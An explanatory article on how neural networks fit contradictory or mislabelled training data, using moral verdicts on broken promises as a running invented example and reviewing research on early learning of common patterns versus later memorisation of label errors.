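# How neural networks fit contradictory training labels, and whether simplicity bias cleans them

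## What contradictory labels are and what training does with them

Supervised learning is machine learning from labeled examples. Each example pairs a case with a label, which is the answer someone recorded for it. A photograph might be labeled "cat", and a short story about a broken promise might be labeled "wrong". A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a case and outputs a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the parameters until those probabilities fit the recorded labels.

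Recorded labels often differ from the correct ones, and this is called label noise whatever the cause. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines, failing sensors and deliberate manipulation among the causes. Moral verdicts, which developers also use to train models, are an awkward source of label noise because people disagree about what is wrong, one person may answer the same question differently on different days, and for many questions nobody has a correct answer to check against.

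Networks trained on mislabelled data usually learn the common pattern before they fit the exceptions. Some people therefore expect a trained model to be more consistent than its labels, and more often right. Others reply that a large network eventually memorises the errors too, or that moral disagreement was never error. Part of this dispute arises because people treat different kinds of contradiction as the same, although training handles them quite differently.

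### Kinds of contradiction

Labels contradict each other in the strictest sense when the same case gets opposite labels. For example, suppose ten people read the same story, in which a man promises to help his sister move house and then stays in bed. Seven call this wrong and three call it acceptable.

Now suppose each of the ten gets a slightly different version, with the sister changed to a brother in one and "stayed in bed" changed to "slept in" in another. Nobody would defend a principle that treats these versions differently, and the verdicts still split seven to three. The changes make no difference to a human reader, but they matter a great deal for a network, which now has ten inputs instead of one.

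Verdicts can also clash across cases that are plainly different. Suppose someone finds it acceptable to break a promise to save two strangers from injury, but wrong to break the same promise to save five. A principle that gives more weight to preventing more injuries can fit either verdict, but not both. Whether the verdicts contradict each other therefore depends on which principles one admits, and learning theory makes that dependence explicit. The learner has a fixed set of candidate rules, called the hypothesis space, and in the standard method that Diochnos describes, it picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. If every rule in the space treats preventing more injuries as a better excuse, the chosen rule must disagree with at least one of the two verdicts. A large network's hypothesis space also includes rules that allow breaking the promise to save two people but not five,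 so training can fit both verdicts without reconciling them.

### One case with ten verdicts

The standard training loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the recorded label. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over all examples. It repeatedly computes which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, then makes those changes.

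*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) writes out the gradient, which depends on the label only through the difference between the model's probability and the label, counted as 1 or 0. An example therefore moves the parameters a lot when the model gives its label a low probability, and hardly at all once the model fits it.

Apply this to the ten verdicts on the identical story. Let $p$ be the model's probability for "wrong". Each of the seven "wrong" labels pushes $p$ up with strength $1-p$, and each of the three "acceptable" labels pushes it down with strength $p$. The pushes balance when

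$$7(1-p) = 3p, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.7.$$

The loss gives the same answer. Averaged over the ten labels it is

$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p),$$

and its slope, $-0.7/p + 0.3/(1-p)$, is zero only at $p = 0.7$. The loss there is 0.611. Sitting on the fence at 0.5 costs 0.693, and confidence is worse still: 0.765 at a probability of 0.9, and 1.389 at 0.99.

Nothing here depends on the numbers seven and three. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, treats the general case, with language models in mind. In their training text the same opening words recur with different continuations: "She is excellent at her role as a" may lead to "doctor" in one place and "lawyer" in another. He splits the loss into two parts:

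$$\text{cross-entropy} = \text{entropy of the labels} + \text{KL divergence}.$$

The entropy depends on the data alone. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between the model's probabilities and the label frequencies; it is never negative, and it is zero only where the two coincide. For the ten verdicts the entropy is 0.611, and no network can get below it. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves the same point as a lemma: for a fixed context, the best prediction under cross-entropy is the histogram of the outcomes observed there. (A soft label, a training target that records the share of people giving each verdict, would put the minimum in the same place.)

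Making a network bigger does not help it fit both labels. Capacity is how much arbitrary information a network can store, often given in bits per parameter. Extra capacity lets a network give different outputs to different inputs, but here there is one input, and it gets one probability. The network may also miss 0.7, which is the optimum only for a model that can set this probability independently of its others. The network's parameters also serve other cases, and training may stop before the probability reaches 0.7.

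A probability of 0.7 still preserves the disagreement, but many applications discard it by reporting only the likelier verdict. The answer is then always "wrong", which is a majority vote among the original judges, and a split of 51 to 49 would produce the same answer as a split of 99 to 1. This makes the system consistent on a story that divided the ten people, but the consistency comes from how the application picks an answer, and the network need not have learned anything about promises to produce it. The vote removes three errors if the seven were right, but it removes the only correct verdicts in the data if the three were right.

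An application that instead samples its verdict from the probabilities will answer "acceptable" about three times in ten. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, defines a model as having memorized repeated noisy labels when its outputs for a case follow the same distribution as the labels people gave that case.

### Cases that differ only in wording

With ten differently worded versions, the loss no longer has a floor of 0.611. A function can assign "wrong" to seven of the texts and "acceptable" to the other three with full confidence, which brings the loss to zero. A network can learn that function only if the changes in wording are enough for it to tell the versions apart.

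Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, gives two different texts different internal states at the last word for essentially every setting of its parameters. The squared distance between the two states is a real-analytic function of the parameters, which is a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume. They rule out the first case by constructing one parameter setting that separates the two texts. Random initialization has probability zero of choosing parameters in the zero-volume set, and they show that gradient descent does not later move the parameters into it. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning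 Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small modification extends the proof from internal states to output probabilities, which are what matter for verdicts.

The injectivity proof treats parameters as real numbers, but computers round them, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that deliberate coarse rounding can give two texts the same internal state. More importantly, two internal states can be different but nearly equal. The network can assign opposite labels to such states only if its output changes steeply between them, and injectivity does not guarantee that training will produce such a change.

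A separate result implies that a network of modest size *could* do it. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) construct a transformer that reproduces arbitrary labels on $N$ texts with a number of parameters that grows only as $\sqrt{N}$, up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem requires consistent labelling, which means that identical inputs must have the same label. In their setting, some texts that a reader would tell apart must also share a label. "Anna let Ben down yesterday" and "Ben let Anna down yesterday" must do so because they contain the same words and end on the same one, and the construction has no information about word order. Working language models add information about word order.

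Memorizing the labels takes little storage. There are $2^N$ ways to assign one of two labels to each of $N$ cases, so a model that can reproduce any such assignment needs roughly $N$ bits, which is 12.5 kilobytes for 100,000 cases.

These are existence results, and a trained network might still do something else. Liu argues that deep networks tend to fit such cases one by one. He uses the example of a group of similar cat photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, each labelled by a paid online worker, sometimes wrongly. On his account, the network memorizes each photograph's label, so it gives each label across the group in the same proportion as the workers did. He calls this a simplification, and it holds only if each case's own label outweighs the influence of its neighbours. Where it holds, the ten versions of the moving-house story again split seven to three,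 but the network now gives each version its own confident verdict, so someone who rephrases the story may get the opposite answer.

### Kinds of wrong label, and ways of fitting them

A random error is a wrong label that nothing in the case predicts, such as a tired annotator's slip of the finger. A patterned error is one that some feature of the case, such as its wording, does predict. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) sets out the finer distinctions used in the statistical literature: labels are noisy "completely at random" if the chance of a mistake depends on nothing, "at random" if it depends only on the correct label, and "not at random" if it also depends on the features of the case. Careless slips by crowd workers are "completely at random", and mistakes on cases that people find hard are "not at random". Real annotators make many mistakes that are "not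 at random". *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports that human mistakes on images are concentrated on the misleading and ambiguous ones, unlike the artificial noise that researchers usually inject.

The distinction matters because random errors leave the ranking of rules intact. Suppose every label flips with the same probability $\eta$, below one half, and a rule is truly mistaken on a share $e$ of cases. The rule then disagrees with the recorded labels on an expected share

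$$\eta + (1-2\eta)\,e.$$

This rises with $e$, so the rule with the fewest true mistakes also has the lowest expected disagreement with the noisy labels. With one label in ten flipped, a perfect rule disagrees with 10 per cent of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on 5 per cent of cases disagrees with 14 per cent. According to Diochnos, this ordering is why choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements still works under random noise. The ordering may not hold when the errors follow a pattern, because a rule that includes the error may match the labels better than the correct rule does.

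A justified exception is a rare verdict that departs from the common pattern but is correct. In a list of verdicts alone, it looks the same as a slip, and only the content of the case can distinguish them.

Memorization means fitting a training label that the rest of the data gives no reason to predict. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects several ways to test for it. One is to train many times with a given example and many times without it, and compare how often the model predicts that example's label. If it does so in 95 per cent of runs with the example and 5 per cent without, the memorization score is 0.9. A memorized label can be a mistake or the correct label for a lone exception.

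Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to find simple functions first, or to prefer them among those that fit. Cleaning means predicting the correct verdict for a case whose recorded verdict is wrong. People who expect cleaning usually expect simplicity bias to cause it, but a network can have simplicity bias without cleaning, because a simple function can also give the wrong verdict.

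Two fractions of the wrongly labelled training cases measure how far cleaning has gone. The memorized fraction, $M$, is the share for which the model predicts the recorded label, and the retained fraction, $R$, is the share for which it predicts the correct one. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) defines both formally, following Liu and colleagues. If there are only two possible labels, $R = 1 - M$, but with ten, a prediction can match neither the recorded label nor the correct one.

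The memorized fraction, $M$, can be above zero without memorization, because a model that errs for reasons unrelated to the noise will sometimes give the recorded wrong label. Baygorrea and Gomes therefore calculate a chance level from how often the model gives that same wrong answer across all cases of the same true class. If the model calls 4 per cent of all truly wrong acts acceptable, an $M$ of 0.04 is no sign of memorization. The term "memorized" is also misleading for patterned errors. $M$ counts such an error as memorized whenever the model repeats it, although removing that one example would change little, because thousands of similar examples have the same label.

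### An invented example: 100,000 broken promises

The following example uses an invented data set of 100,000 stories about broken promises, no two worded alike, with one verdict each. Its proportions are also invented and do not estimate how often people contradict themselves. The correct verdicts are stipulated too.

| Cases | Recorded verdict | Correct verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
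| 84,000 | wrong | wrong | The verdict follows the common rule |
| 10,000 | acceptable | wrong | Random slip |
| 5,000 | acceptable | wrong | Patterned error: leniency only because the promise-breaker tells the story |
| 1,000 | acceptable | acceptable | Justified exception: someone extracted the promise by threat |

Label noise affects 15,000 of the 100,000 cases, or 15 per cent. Since every story is worded differently, a large enough network can fit every verdict. Training can also end in other ways, and four possible outcomes show how much the measures can differ.

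| Model | Agrees with recorded verdicts | Agrees with correct verdicts | Memorized fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "wrong" every time | 84% | 99% | 0 |
| Answers "wrong" except in the 5,000 lenient cases | 89% | 94% | 1/3 |
| Reproduces every recorded verdict | 100% | 85% | 1 |
| Gives the correct verdict every time | 85% | 100% | 0 |

The model that always answers "wrong" corrects every error in the data but misjudges every justified exception. Its memorized fraction equals the fully correct model's, because the 1,000 promises made under threat are labeled correctly and so are not counted. Ranking the four models by agreement with the recorded verdicts would put the correct model third.

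## The view that training cleans labels because common patterns are learned first

People who expect training to clean labels argue that a real network comes close to the model that always answers "wrong" before it fits every verdict. Gradient descent finds the rule that most stories share well before it finds the details that distinguish each mislabeled story. In between, the network predicts the correct verdict even for the mislabeled stories, so stopping training then gives a model more accurate than its labels.

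### Simple patterns before noise

The idea grew out of a finding by Zhang and colleagues that standard networks can fit labels assigned entirely at random. Such networks could also fit real data without learning its patterns, yet networks trained on real data do well on new cases. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) asked whether networks fit real data in the same way as they fit noise. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared the results with those from copies of the data in which random labels or random pixels replaced the real ones.

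In one experiment they trained a network from 100 random starting points, each time for a single epoch (one pass through the training data), and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If a network stores examples one by one, they should all be about equally hard to learn. When the inputs were random pixels, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. With real digits, the network classified some examples correctly almost every time and others almost never, as one would expect if a few patterns explain most of the data and some examples fit them badly.

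Training time supported the same conclusion. Networks took longer to fit more data, but the delay grew much faster when part of the data was noise, because new random examples, unlike new real digits, repeat little of what the network has already learned. Arpit and colleagues also estimated how complicated the learned functions were by measuring the share of images whose predicted label would change if the pixels were altered slightly. That share was much higher for networks trained on noise.

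Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested far more noise in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept every correctly labelled image and added randomly labelled ones, up to 100 for each clean image on MNIST. One random label in ten is correct by chance, so at the highest noise level, on average, 11 of every 101 labels were correct and each wrong digit accounted for 10. A convolutional network trained on this data still classified 91 per cent of clean test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, with 10 random labels per clean one, the best network reached 85 per cent.

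Most of these experiments reused the same images, so a single image carried about a hundred contradictory labels. The network must have pooled labels across many images that look alike, because a majority vote on a single image would usually pick a wrong digit. The correct digit led by only 1 label on average, while the count of any one digit among 100 random labels typically varies by about 3 in either direction. Rolnick and colleagues also ran a version on part of MNIST in which the noisy labels went to different images, and the results were essentially identical.

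This robustness depended on the correct label remaining the most common one for its class, if only by a small margin, and on having enough clean examples. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

### How agreeing examples win early

Neither paper proved why networks learn common patterns first. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes that Arpit and colleagues observed the effect without rigorously explaining it. Liu and colleagues, whose gradient formula appeared above, gave a proof for a very simple case.

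Their examples are points in a space of $p$ dimensions. Points of one class scatter around a centre $v$, which has length 1, and points of the other class around $-v$. The scatter has spread $\sigma$ in every dimension, so across many dimensions its length is about $\sigma\sqrt{p}$, far more than the length of $v$. Each example therefore consists almost entirely of scatter that the other examples don't share. The recorded label $y_i$ of example $x_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong. A linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the coordinates, has to find the direction $v$.

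At the start the classifier gives every example a probability near one half, so all examples push with about the same strength. Gradient descent moves the weights in the average direction

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i \;\approx\; (1-2\eta)\,v \;+\; \text{scatter of length about } \sigma\sqrt{p/n}.$$

A correctly labelled example contributes $+v$ and a mislabelled one $-v$, so the average contribution is $(1-2\eta)v$. The parts peculiar to each example point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. If $\sigma$ is small enough, the $(1-2\eta)v$ term dominates, and the classifier turns toward $v$ even though no single example shows $v$ clearly. It then assigns most of the mislabelled examples their true labels.

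After this success, the model gives a high probability to the recorded label of each correctly labelled example and a low probability to that of each mislabelled one. The correctly labelled examples therefore contribute less to the gradient and the mislabelled ones contribute more. The gradient turns away from $v$ and toward directions at right angles to it, where the peculiar parts lie. Liu and colleagues prove that when $p$ lies between $(1-\eta)n$ and $n$, there are enough such directions to fit every label, and gradient descent eventually does. They saw the same two stages in a deep network on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent of the labels flipped, and designed a training penalty to keep the model's predictions close to its early ones.

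The theorem is about a linear classifier, so early cleaning does not require a deep network. But the correct labels must share a direction that is visible from the first training step.

### The same calculation for broken promises

This example uses the 84,000 stories from the invented data set that follow the common rule and the 10,000 that are random slips. It leaves out the lenient verdicts and the promises made under threat. We assume that each of these 94,000 stories has one feature they all share, a broken promise, and one feature of its own, such as an unusual name. To keep the arithmetic simple, we also assume that all features have the same strength.

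At a starting probability of 0.5 for "wrong", each rule case pushes the shared feature toward "wrong" with strength 0.5, and each slip pushes it the other way with strength 0.5. The net push is

$$84{,}000 \times 0.5 - 10{,}000 \times 0.5 = 37{,}000$$

units. A feature that belongs to one story receives 0.5. The shared feature therefore starts to move 74,000 times as fast as any peculiar one, and the network learns the rule before the peculiar features have changed noticeably.

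The shared feature settles where the two groups balance:

$$84{,}000\,(1-p) = 10{,}000\,p, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac{84}{94} \approx 0.894.$$

At this point the model answers "wrong" for all 94,000 stories. Its answers correct every slip but match only 89.4 per cent of the recorded verdicts.

The pushes on the shared feature now cancel, but each story still pushes on its own unique feature, with strength 0.894 for a slip and 0.106 for a rule case. Nothing cancels these pushes, because no other story has that feature. The average loss is 0.339, the lowest possible using the shared feature alone. Each slip contributes 2.24 to that average, and each rule case contributes 0.11. Memorization begins now because fitting individual slips has become the main way to reduce the loss further.

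The ratio of 74,000 exaggerates how long the clean period lasts. Real stories have many peculiar features, and in Liu and colleagues' model the peculiar part of an example is much larger than the shared part. A network can then fit a slip by changing many weights slightly, which takes far fewer steps. The network still learns the rule before the slips, as long as the rule cases agree on some feature that it can use from the start.

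### Why simple functions come first

The calculation takes the features as given, whereas a deep network learns its own. Networks also show spectral bias, which means they usually fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. The rule about broken promises varies slowly because it gives similar stories the same verdict. Memorizing a labelling slip requires a function that varies rapidly, because the verdict must flip for one story and flip back for its neighbours.

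A linear model trained on squared error shows how such an order can arise. Its remaining error can be split into components, each of which shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. Suppose a smooth component shrinks by 10 per cent per step and a spiky one by 0.1 per cent. After 50 steps, 0.5 per cent of the smooth error and 95 per cent of the spiky error remain. After 5,000 steps, only 0.7 per cent of the spiky error remains, so the bias delays fitting the spiky component but does not prevent it. Very wide networks behave approximately like this model, and their smooth components usually shrink faster.

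Stacking layers can make the separation sharper. As *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* recounts, earlier work on deep linear networks, which consist of several linear layers in a row, found that they first learn the largest singular values of the matrix that correlates inputs with outputs. A singular value measures how strongly one pattern in the inputs goes with one pattern in the labels. With two layers, uncorrelated inputs and small starting weights, the strength $a$ of a pattern with singular value $s$ follows

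$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s-a),$$

with time in suitable units. Growth is proportional to the strength already reached, so a strong pattern shoots up while a weak one has barely started. A pattern with a tenth of the singular value takes roughly ten times as long.

The broader claim is that networks learn increasingly complex functions during training, fitting the common rule early and memorizing the label errors late. When a misleading feature gives a simpler function than the correct rule does, this bias toward simplicity favours the error.

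### Recent tests

Baygorrea and Gomes measured how complete the early cleaning is. They trained a network with two hidden layers and about 670,000 parameters on the 60,000 training images of MNIST. They replaced between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels, each with a digit chosen uniformly from the other nine, and ran each setting ten times for 200 epochs. The table gives the retained and memorized fractions, $R$ and $M$, and the accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

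| Wrong labels | Retained fraction, epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Memorized fraction, epoch 200 | Test accuracy, epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.963 | 0.973 | 0.979 | 0.855 |
| 40% | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.659 |
| 60% | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.430 |
| 80% | 0.828 | 0.863 | 0.962 | 0.200 |

These figures are the best available support for the cleaning view. With 40 per cent of the labels wrong, the network at epoch 5 gave the correct digit for almost 96 per cent of the mislabelled images. In every setting, it had memorized at most 3 per cent of the wrong labels by then. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, memorization set in around epochs 10 to 12, and the network had memorized half of the wrong labels by about epoch 20. By the end of training it had memorized nearly all of them, and its test accuracy had dropped to roughly the share of training labels that were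 correct.

The label counts explain the result at 80 per cent corruption. Each digit kept its correct label in 20 per cent of cases, while each of the nine wrong labels appeared in only 8.9 per cent, so the correct label was still the most common by a wide margin. If the only options are "wrong" and "acceptable", corrupting 80 per cent of the verdicts makes the incorrect verdict the common pattern, and the network would learn that pattern first by the same mechanism. Baygorrea and Gomes also tested a network trained with every label incorrect. Test accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, far below the 10 per cent expected from random guessing, because the network had learned which digit each image was never labelled as.

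The result was different with pair-flip noise, which changes every corrupted label to the next digit up, so that a 3 always becomes a 4. At 40 per cent corruption, 60 per cent of labels are correct and the other 40 per cent all name the next digit. After one epoch the memorized fraction was already 0.210, but the chance level was 0.194. The network was classifying about a fifth of the images as the next digit whether or not their own labels were corrupted, so it had learned part of the error as if it were a rule. After correction for chance, memorization also reached 10 per cent sooner, at epoch 6.9, compared with epoch 12.0 when the same share of wrong labels was spread over nine digits.

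Moral verdicts with two options resemble the pair-flip runs in one respect: each wrong label can only be the other option. The high retained fractions under evenly spread noise therefore overstate what to expect from a data set that records only "wrong" or "acceptable", at least when the error rate is high. At the 10 or 20 per cent error rate that a careful data set might have, pair-flip noise did much less damage early in training, with a memorized fraction of about 0.01 after one epoch.

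Language models can follow the same sequence. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5 per cent of which had a wrong sum. For example, the model might see 3012 + 2473 with the answer 7143 instead of 5485. Each wrong answer differed from the correct sum in every digit, so the model could not get any of its digits by adding correctly. They scored the first digit of the model's answer.

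By step 4,000 the model gave the correct first digit for nearly 100 per cent of the additions whose training answers were wrong, although it had never seen their correct answers. After about step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong training answers. By the end it reproduced almost all of them and still did almost perfectly on new additions. A larger model went through the same sequence on a second task, which involved answering questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?"

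Du and colleagues then decoded the trained models' internal state after each layer as if it were the final one. For the memorized additions, the state after the third of four layers still decoded to the correct digit in about half of the cases, and the wrong digit appeared only after the last layer. In the task about people, they erased the information about who Adam's mentor is from the internal state. This substantially reduced the model's recall of wrong answers, although a model that had stored those answers in a simple lookup table would not need that information. Memorization in these tasks seems to be a late adjustment to a computation that otherwise still follows the rule.

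This result gives the cleaning view encouraging but limited support. A user who asks about one of the memorized additions gets the wrong answer, regardless of what the third layer contains. The first digit of a sum is also easy to predict, because the first digits of the two numbers nearly determine it. Du and colleagues explicitly do not claim that networks always learn the rule first.

### Noisy labels first

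Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, report the opposite order. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113. In this task, the network adds two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. They used half of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and gave a share of these a random wrong answer. Each update used the whole training set (full-batch training).

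In the first epochs, accuracy on the wrong labels rose sooner than accuracy on the correct ones. The gap was modest, but it appeared with several optimizers, whether or not the network was large enough to fit all the labels. It was widest when few labels were wrong, which is when the cleaning view should be most likely to hold. The networks learned the rule long after they had fitted the training data.

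The networks had still learned the rule. When such a network trains on correct data, each hidden unit develops weights that rise and fall like a wave across the numbers from 0 to 112, and combining many waves of different frequencies produces the right sum. Liu and Lu took networks trained with 80 per cent wrong labels and kept only the strongest frequency in each unit. The filtered networks reached near-perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, because the deleted frequencies had mostly stored the wrong answers. A similar filter on a transformer cut its accuracy on the wrong labels from 100 to 36.8 per cent and raised test accuracy from 76.8 to 87.8 per cent.

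This is the most striking evidence that a network can memorize bad labels without losing the rule. But the filter works only if one knows in advance what form the rule takes inside the network. When Liu and Lu instead selected whole units by a general measure of importance, without assuming waves, accuracy improved much less. Moral rules have no known counterpart to these frequencies, so the filter is of little practical help with moral verdicts.

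### What differs between the set-ups

Liu and Lu attribute the reversed order to full-batch training. They argue that every full-batch update includes the same wrong labels, so a direction that helps fit them keeps recurring. Small batches contain different wrong labels each time, so a direction that helps fit those in one batch doesn't carry over to the next. Baygorrea and Gomes used batches of 256, which is consistent with this explanation. Liu and Lu add that the wrong labels are few, so each can receive a larger push. Their small number can't explain the larger push alone, because a smaller group also contributes a smaller total push to divide among its members.

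To show that the effect is not limited to arithmetic, they trained a network on MNIST with full batches and 5 per cent of the labels wrong. After the first epoch, accuracy was 10.87 per cent on the wrong labels and 2.86 per cent on the correct ones. This is weak evidence, because a network that had learned nothing about the wrong labels would score about the same on them. If it misclassifies 97.14 per cent of images, and the wrong labels are drawn evenly from the other nine digits, its answer will match the wrong label in about one ninth of those cases, or 10.8 per cent of images. After the second epoch, accuracy was 6.47 per cent on the wrong labels and 46.29 per cent on the correct ones, and the same calculation gives 6.0 per cent for the wrong labels.

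A random guess would match a wrong label less than once in a hundred tries, so luck does not explain the arithmetic result. Full-batch training is not enough to explain it either, because the proof by Liu and colleagues also assumes that every update uses all the data, and in that setting the model's predictions favor the correct labels early in training.

A more basic difference is that in the promise stories, a single feature predicts the verdict, and all the rule cases push the network's weight on that feature in the same direction from the first training step. In modular addition, no single feature predicts the answer. If the first number is 5, every answer from 0 to 112 is equally likely until the second number is known. The correct labels follow a shared rule, but until the network learns to combine the two numbers, they don't push its weights in a common direction, and it can't predict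 them any better than the wrong labels.

This explains why correct labels lose their advantage, but the structure of the task may be why wrong labels gain one. Suppose the training set gives 5 + 7 the correct answer, 12. Every other correctly labelled pair that contains a 5 has a different answer, so those pairs all train the network away from answering 12 when it sees a 5. Now suppose the training set gives 5 + 7 the wrong answer, 20. The pair 5 + 15 equals 20, so if it is in the training set with its correct answer, it trains the network toward answering 20 when it sees a 5. The pair 7 + 13 does the same for 7. Wrong labels would then get early support from correct examples, while correct labels would not, and the support would be greatest when few labels are wrong, as Liu and Lu observed. Testing this conjecture would require training with both full and small batches on a task whose rule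 is also hidden at the start but which lacks this arithmetic structure.

Most everyday moral judgements probably resemble the promise stories, in that a single feature, such as a lie or an injury, does a lot to help predict the verdict. For these, a network should learn the common rule first and fit the random errors in the labels later. Some verdicts depend on a combination of features, none of which is informative alone, and for those correct labels may have little or no early advantage.

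## The view that networks store the exceptions, and sometimes need to

Cleaning was temporary in most of these experiments, because the networks later memorized the wrong labels. People who expect trained models to reproduce errors in their training labels see this as the normal outcome. They argue that a modern network has enough capacity to memorize every wrong label, that it will do so if training goes on long enough, and that the memorized errors then affect its predictions on new cases. Some add that a network that never memorized unusual labels would be less accurate, because some of those labels are correct.

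### Networks that fit random labels

The classic demonstration is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard image networks with the same settings as for the real labels. A network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100 per cent accuracy on the 50,000 random labels. It scored 9.78 per cent on test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

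They also randomized only part of the CIFAR-10 labels, which is closer to what happens with human verdicts. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, and their error on test images rose steadily with the share of random labels. The usual precautions against overfitting did not reliably stop networks from fitting random labels. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, one network failed to fit them, but others still did so perfectly.

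These results rule out a simplicity bias so strong that training can reach only simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that networks with such a bias would fit random labels poorly even during training.

### How much storage the slips need

Zhang and colleagues' network had 33 parameters for each label, but it may not have needed that many to store them. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured directly how many parameters storage takes. They trained small language models, mostly with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on random strings of tokens, the units of text a language model reads. Random strings have no pattern, so a model can predict them only by storing them.

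Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. If a trained model assigns probability $q$ to a string, a code based on the model can record the string in about $-\log_2 q$ bits. The saving, $704 + \log_2 q$, is the amount memorized. As Morris and colleagues added strings, the total saving rose and then levelled off, and they took the maximum as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models using 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for those using 32-bit numbers, and they give 3.6 as the general figure. They call their estimate a lower bound because gradient descent may miss parameter settings that store more.

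Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites both this figure and an earlier one of about 2 bits per parameter, which Allen-Zhu and Li derived from invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for its own family of transformers, measured with random labels.

In the invented data set of 100,000 promise stories, 10,000 verdicts are random slips. A model that already knows the correct verdicts can reproduce the slips if it also stores which tenth of the stories they belong to. That takes

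$$-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.469$$

bits per story, or about 46,900 bits in total, which is less than 6 kilobytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the slips need about 13,000 parameters. At 2 bits they need about 23,000, and at 0.78 bits about 60,000. A language model with 8 billion parameters could hold them more than 100,000 times over even on the lowest estimate, so lack of capacity does not force a modern model to discard slips.

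The calculation counts only the capacity needed to store a list of story numbers, but a network also needs parameters to recognise each story from its text before it can apply a stored exception. The slips also share the network's capacity with everything else in the training data. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models stored details of individual passages until they reached capacity, then stored fewer and relied more on shared patterns. Large language models train on far more text than they could store, so they may have little capacity to spare for the slips.

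Storage also takes time. One of Morris and colleagues' models stored little more than half as much from 8 million random strings as it did from smaller sets, even after roughly 250 passes over the strings. They expected it to store more with further training. If a developer trains a model on a set of verdicts for only two or three passes, it may therefore store few of the slips, however large it is.

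### What stored errors do to new cases

A memorised labelling error matters little if it affects only the story it came with. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by how much error remains on new cases as the number of noisy training examples grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error falls to the lowest level any predictor could reach, catastrophic if the method ends up no better than guessing (50 per cent error with two equally common verdicts), and tempered if the error settles in between.

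Copying the label of the most similar training example leads to tempered overfitting. If one label in ten is wrong at random, this method gets about one new case in ten wrong, no matter how many examples it has. A polynomial forced through every noisy point can overfit catastrophically, swinging so wildly between the points that it is useless. For overfitting to be benign, the learned function must depart from the rule only in a tiny region around each mislabelled example.

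Mallinar and colleagues trained an image network to separate animals from vehicles, with some labels flipped, until it fitted every label. Its test error rose with the noise and levelled off above zero as they added data, so the overfitting was tempered. On a two-class version of MNIST, the same architecture was benign after one epoch of training but tempered when trained until it fitted every label.

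Other researchers have proved that some methods overfit benignly. Mallinar and colleagues reply that many of these proofs require at least as many input dimensions as examples, whereas in practice the dimension stays fixed while the data grow. They also find that for some related methods the excess error shrinks as the dimension rises. Language models work with many dimensions, so the image results may overstate how much overfitting harms them.

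Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, studied which images networks misclassify. They labelled 50,000 CIFAR-10 images as "animal" or "object", then changed the label of 30 per cent of the cats to "object", which made 3 per cent of all labels wrong. A network that fitted all of these labels classified about 30 per cent of new cats as objects, while its answers on other animals hardly changed. The labels did not identify which animals were cats. A classifier that minimised errors would have classified every cat as an animal, because 70 per cent of the training cats had that label.

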